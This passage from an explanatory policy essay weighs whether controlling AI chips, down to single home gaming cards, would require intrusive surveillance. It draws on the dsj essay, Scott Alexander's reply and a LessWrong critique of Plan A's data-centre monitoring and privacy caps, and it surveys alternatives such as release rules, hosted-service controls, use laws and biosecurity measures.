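The third premise depends on how small the controlled unit is. If the unit is a cluster of thousands of AI chips, the state needs to know about a few thousand companies and institutions, many of which already deal with regulators. If it is one gaming card, the state needs records on roughly 240 million people, the estimate used earlier for a registry. Finding every unreported card would require intrusive searches of their homes, which the Fourth Amendment and Article 8 protect, while finding data centres would not.

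*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay that its author also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name dsj, gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise. The author claims to be an expert on the computing that AI requires and to have had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The essay argues against comparing AI chips with uranium. A government can monitor uranium without monitoring electricity users, because uranium in large quantities has only two main uses. AI chips are general-purpose machines, so monitoring them closely means monitoring what people do with them.

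The author spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses of a chip while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there was probably none. One researcher's failure doesn't prove that no such method exists, but no tested method does this on home machines, and the 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining shows how hard it is to block even a single, well-known calculation. The essay overstates its case when it argues that strict control of supply, as well as of use, would harm privacy, because a registry of large data centres would record very little about most people. The author accepts some export controls and customer checks, though.

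The essay focuses on the fifth premise. Its author fears that whoever controlled the world's computing supply could lock in a permanent authoritarian government, particularly while democracies are weakening. In a forum comment, dsj calls this a neglected catastrophic risk of AI, not a reason to doubt the others. The essay doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is, beyond stating the author's belief that the risk is probably greater than the one strict controls would prevent. The essay is right, though, that such controls would have drawbacks besides delaying AI progress.

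### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander answers this argument on Astral Codex Ten by rejecting the third premise. Plan A's registration rules apply to companies, and he can't see why more paperwork for them would lead to a police state. He expects the plan to make AI chips perhaps a few per cent more expensive. If prices fall 30 per cent a year, a 3 per cent rise would mean buyers wait about a month longer for the same price.

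He separates the direct cost of a rule from the cost of enforcing it. His example of high enforcement costs is the American ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and to police stopping and searching people in the street. The example also limits his reply, because graphics cards, like cocaine, are small, easy to hide and in private hands. His defence is convincing for Plan A because Plan A leaves current home hardware alone, but it would not work for a government that lowered the threshold until it covered single cards.

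Alexander also points out how much surveillance people already accept. Banks must know who their customers are, and his own bank knows where he bought a $9.99 sandwich. OpenAI monitors conversations with its chatbot. It banned one user's account over violent scenarios some months before the user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to tell the police, but did not tell them. The case is evidence that monitoring exists and can fail, but it doesn't justify adding more.

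Privacy is also a reason to own a home machine. When a model runs on the user's own computer, no company's staff can read the conversation, and the police would have to seize the machine to get it. A rule that pushed home users to hosted services would remove that privacy even if no inspector ever entered a house.

### Monitoring moved to the data centre

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A on the forum LessWrong, describes how a plan that leaves homes alone could still produce extensive surveillance. By its account, nearly all AI work would run in data centres where governments could read it unencrypted through optical taps, devices that copy the light signals in a cable. If, as the critique predicts, businesses, engineers and politicians come to rely on AI for almost everything, these taps would give governments access to most of economic and political life.

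Plan A does include some privacy for consumers through zero data retention, a rule that the AI company keeps no record of what its users type. But it sets limits on how much computing could run that way:

| Type of service | Worldwide cap in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Consumer use with zero data retention | 100,000 |
| A weaker, "probabilistic" version | 100 million |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

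The first cap is a millionth of the last and equals one H100-equivalent for every 80,000 people on Earth. About 300,000 RTX 5090s would match it, so the gaming cards already in homes may well provide more private computing than the whole consumer quota. But Plan A bans training new open-weight models, so home users would have to rely on increasingly old ones. According to the critique, the plan has elaborate measures to stop the United States or China from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to make either government respect the privacy rules.

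In a reply from the AI Futures Project, the writer concedes part of this, saying that Plan A would still work acceptably without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of private use. The writer also argues that surveillance would be worse under the main alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. That may be true, but the comparison does not add a safeguard to Plan A. Another participant in the discussion objects that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that concentrates it, which the governments in charge would prefer.

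Alexander similarly worries in Astral Codex Ten that a less idealistic government could adopt Plan A's ban on open weights but drop the requirement to publish the research behind new models, which is supposed to compensate for the ban. Plan A intends that requirement to leave about ten companies in three to six countries with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Even if it did, it would help other companies more than private owners, who could read the published method but couldn't afford to repeat the training.

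### Controls that leave home hardware alone

A government can try to prevent harm at other points, most of which involve fewer people than the ownership of graphics cards.

A state could require developers to test models before publishing their weights, or ban them from publishing the most dangerous ones. This would restrict home users without any search, because they can't run a model that nobody releases. Alexander thinks the market might have the same effect, since recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train and companies may not give away one that cost $10 billion. But a country's release rule can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or bind developers in other countries. Most open-weight models are Chinese, so the effectiveness of an American rule would depend heavily on China adopting its own. Researchers and people who want privacy would also lose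 access to newer models.

Hosted services are the easiest to control. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 a letter from the US government led to a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, going offline within a day. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government allowed its return only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. No authority could shut down a downloaded model this way. Strict rules for hosted services may even push some users towards home machines, where such safeguards can't be imposed.

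States can also punish harmful uses. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) finds that American state laws concentrate on the uses of AI with the most potential for harm, and Montana's Act allows laws against fraud and deepfakes. Fraud committed with a home model is the same crime as fraud committed by telephone. Such laws do not burden other owners, but they mostly take effect after the harm is done, and police may never identify an offender who works from another country.

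Governments can control the materials for biological and chemical weapons, since making one takes physical supplies as well as advice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts listed chemicals, and many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check requests for dangerous sequences. These controls apply to a few suppliers and work regardless of which AI model gave the advice. However, suppliers and countries differ in how carefully they check, and the controls do not prevent cyberattacks or fraud, which need no special materials.

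The remaining option is to make society harder to harm, for example by fixing software flaws quickly, watching for disease outbreaks and preparing vaccines. These defences protect people from attackers using either home machines or data centres, but they are slow to build, and someone has to pay for them everywhere. If frontier abilities reach home computers in a year and a hospital system needs three years to replace its vulnerable software, the hospitals would be exposed for about two years. Some attacks may have no good defence at any price.
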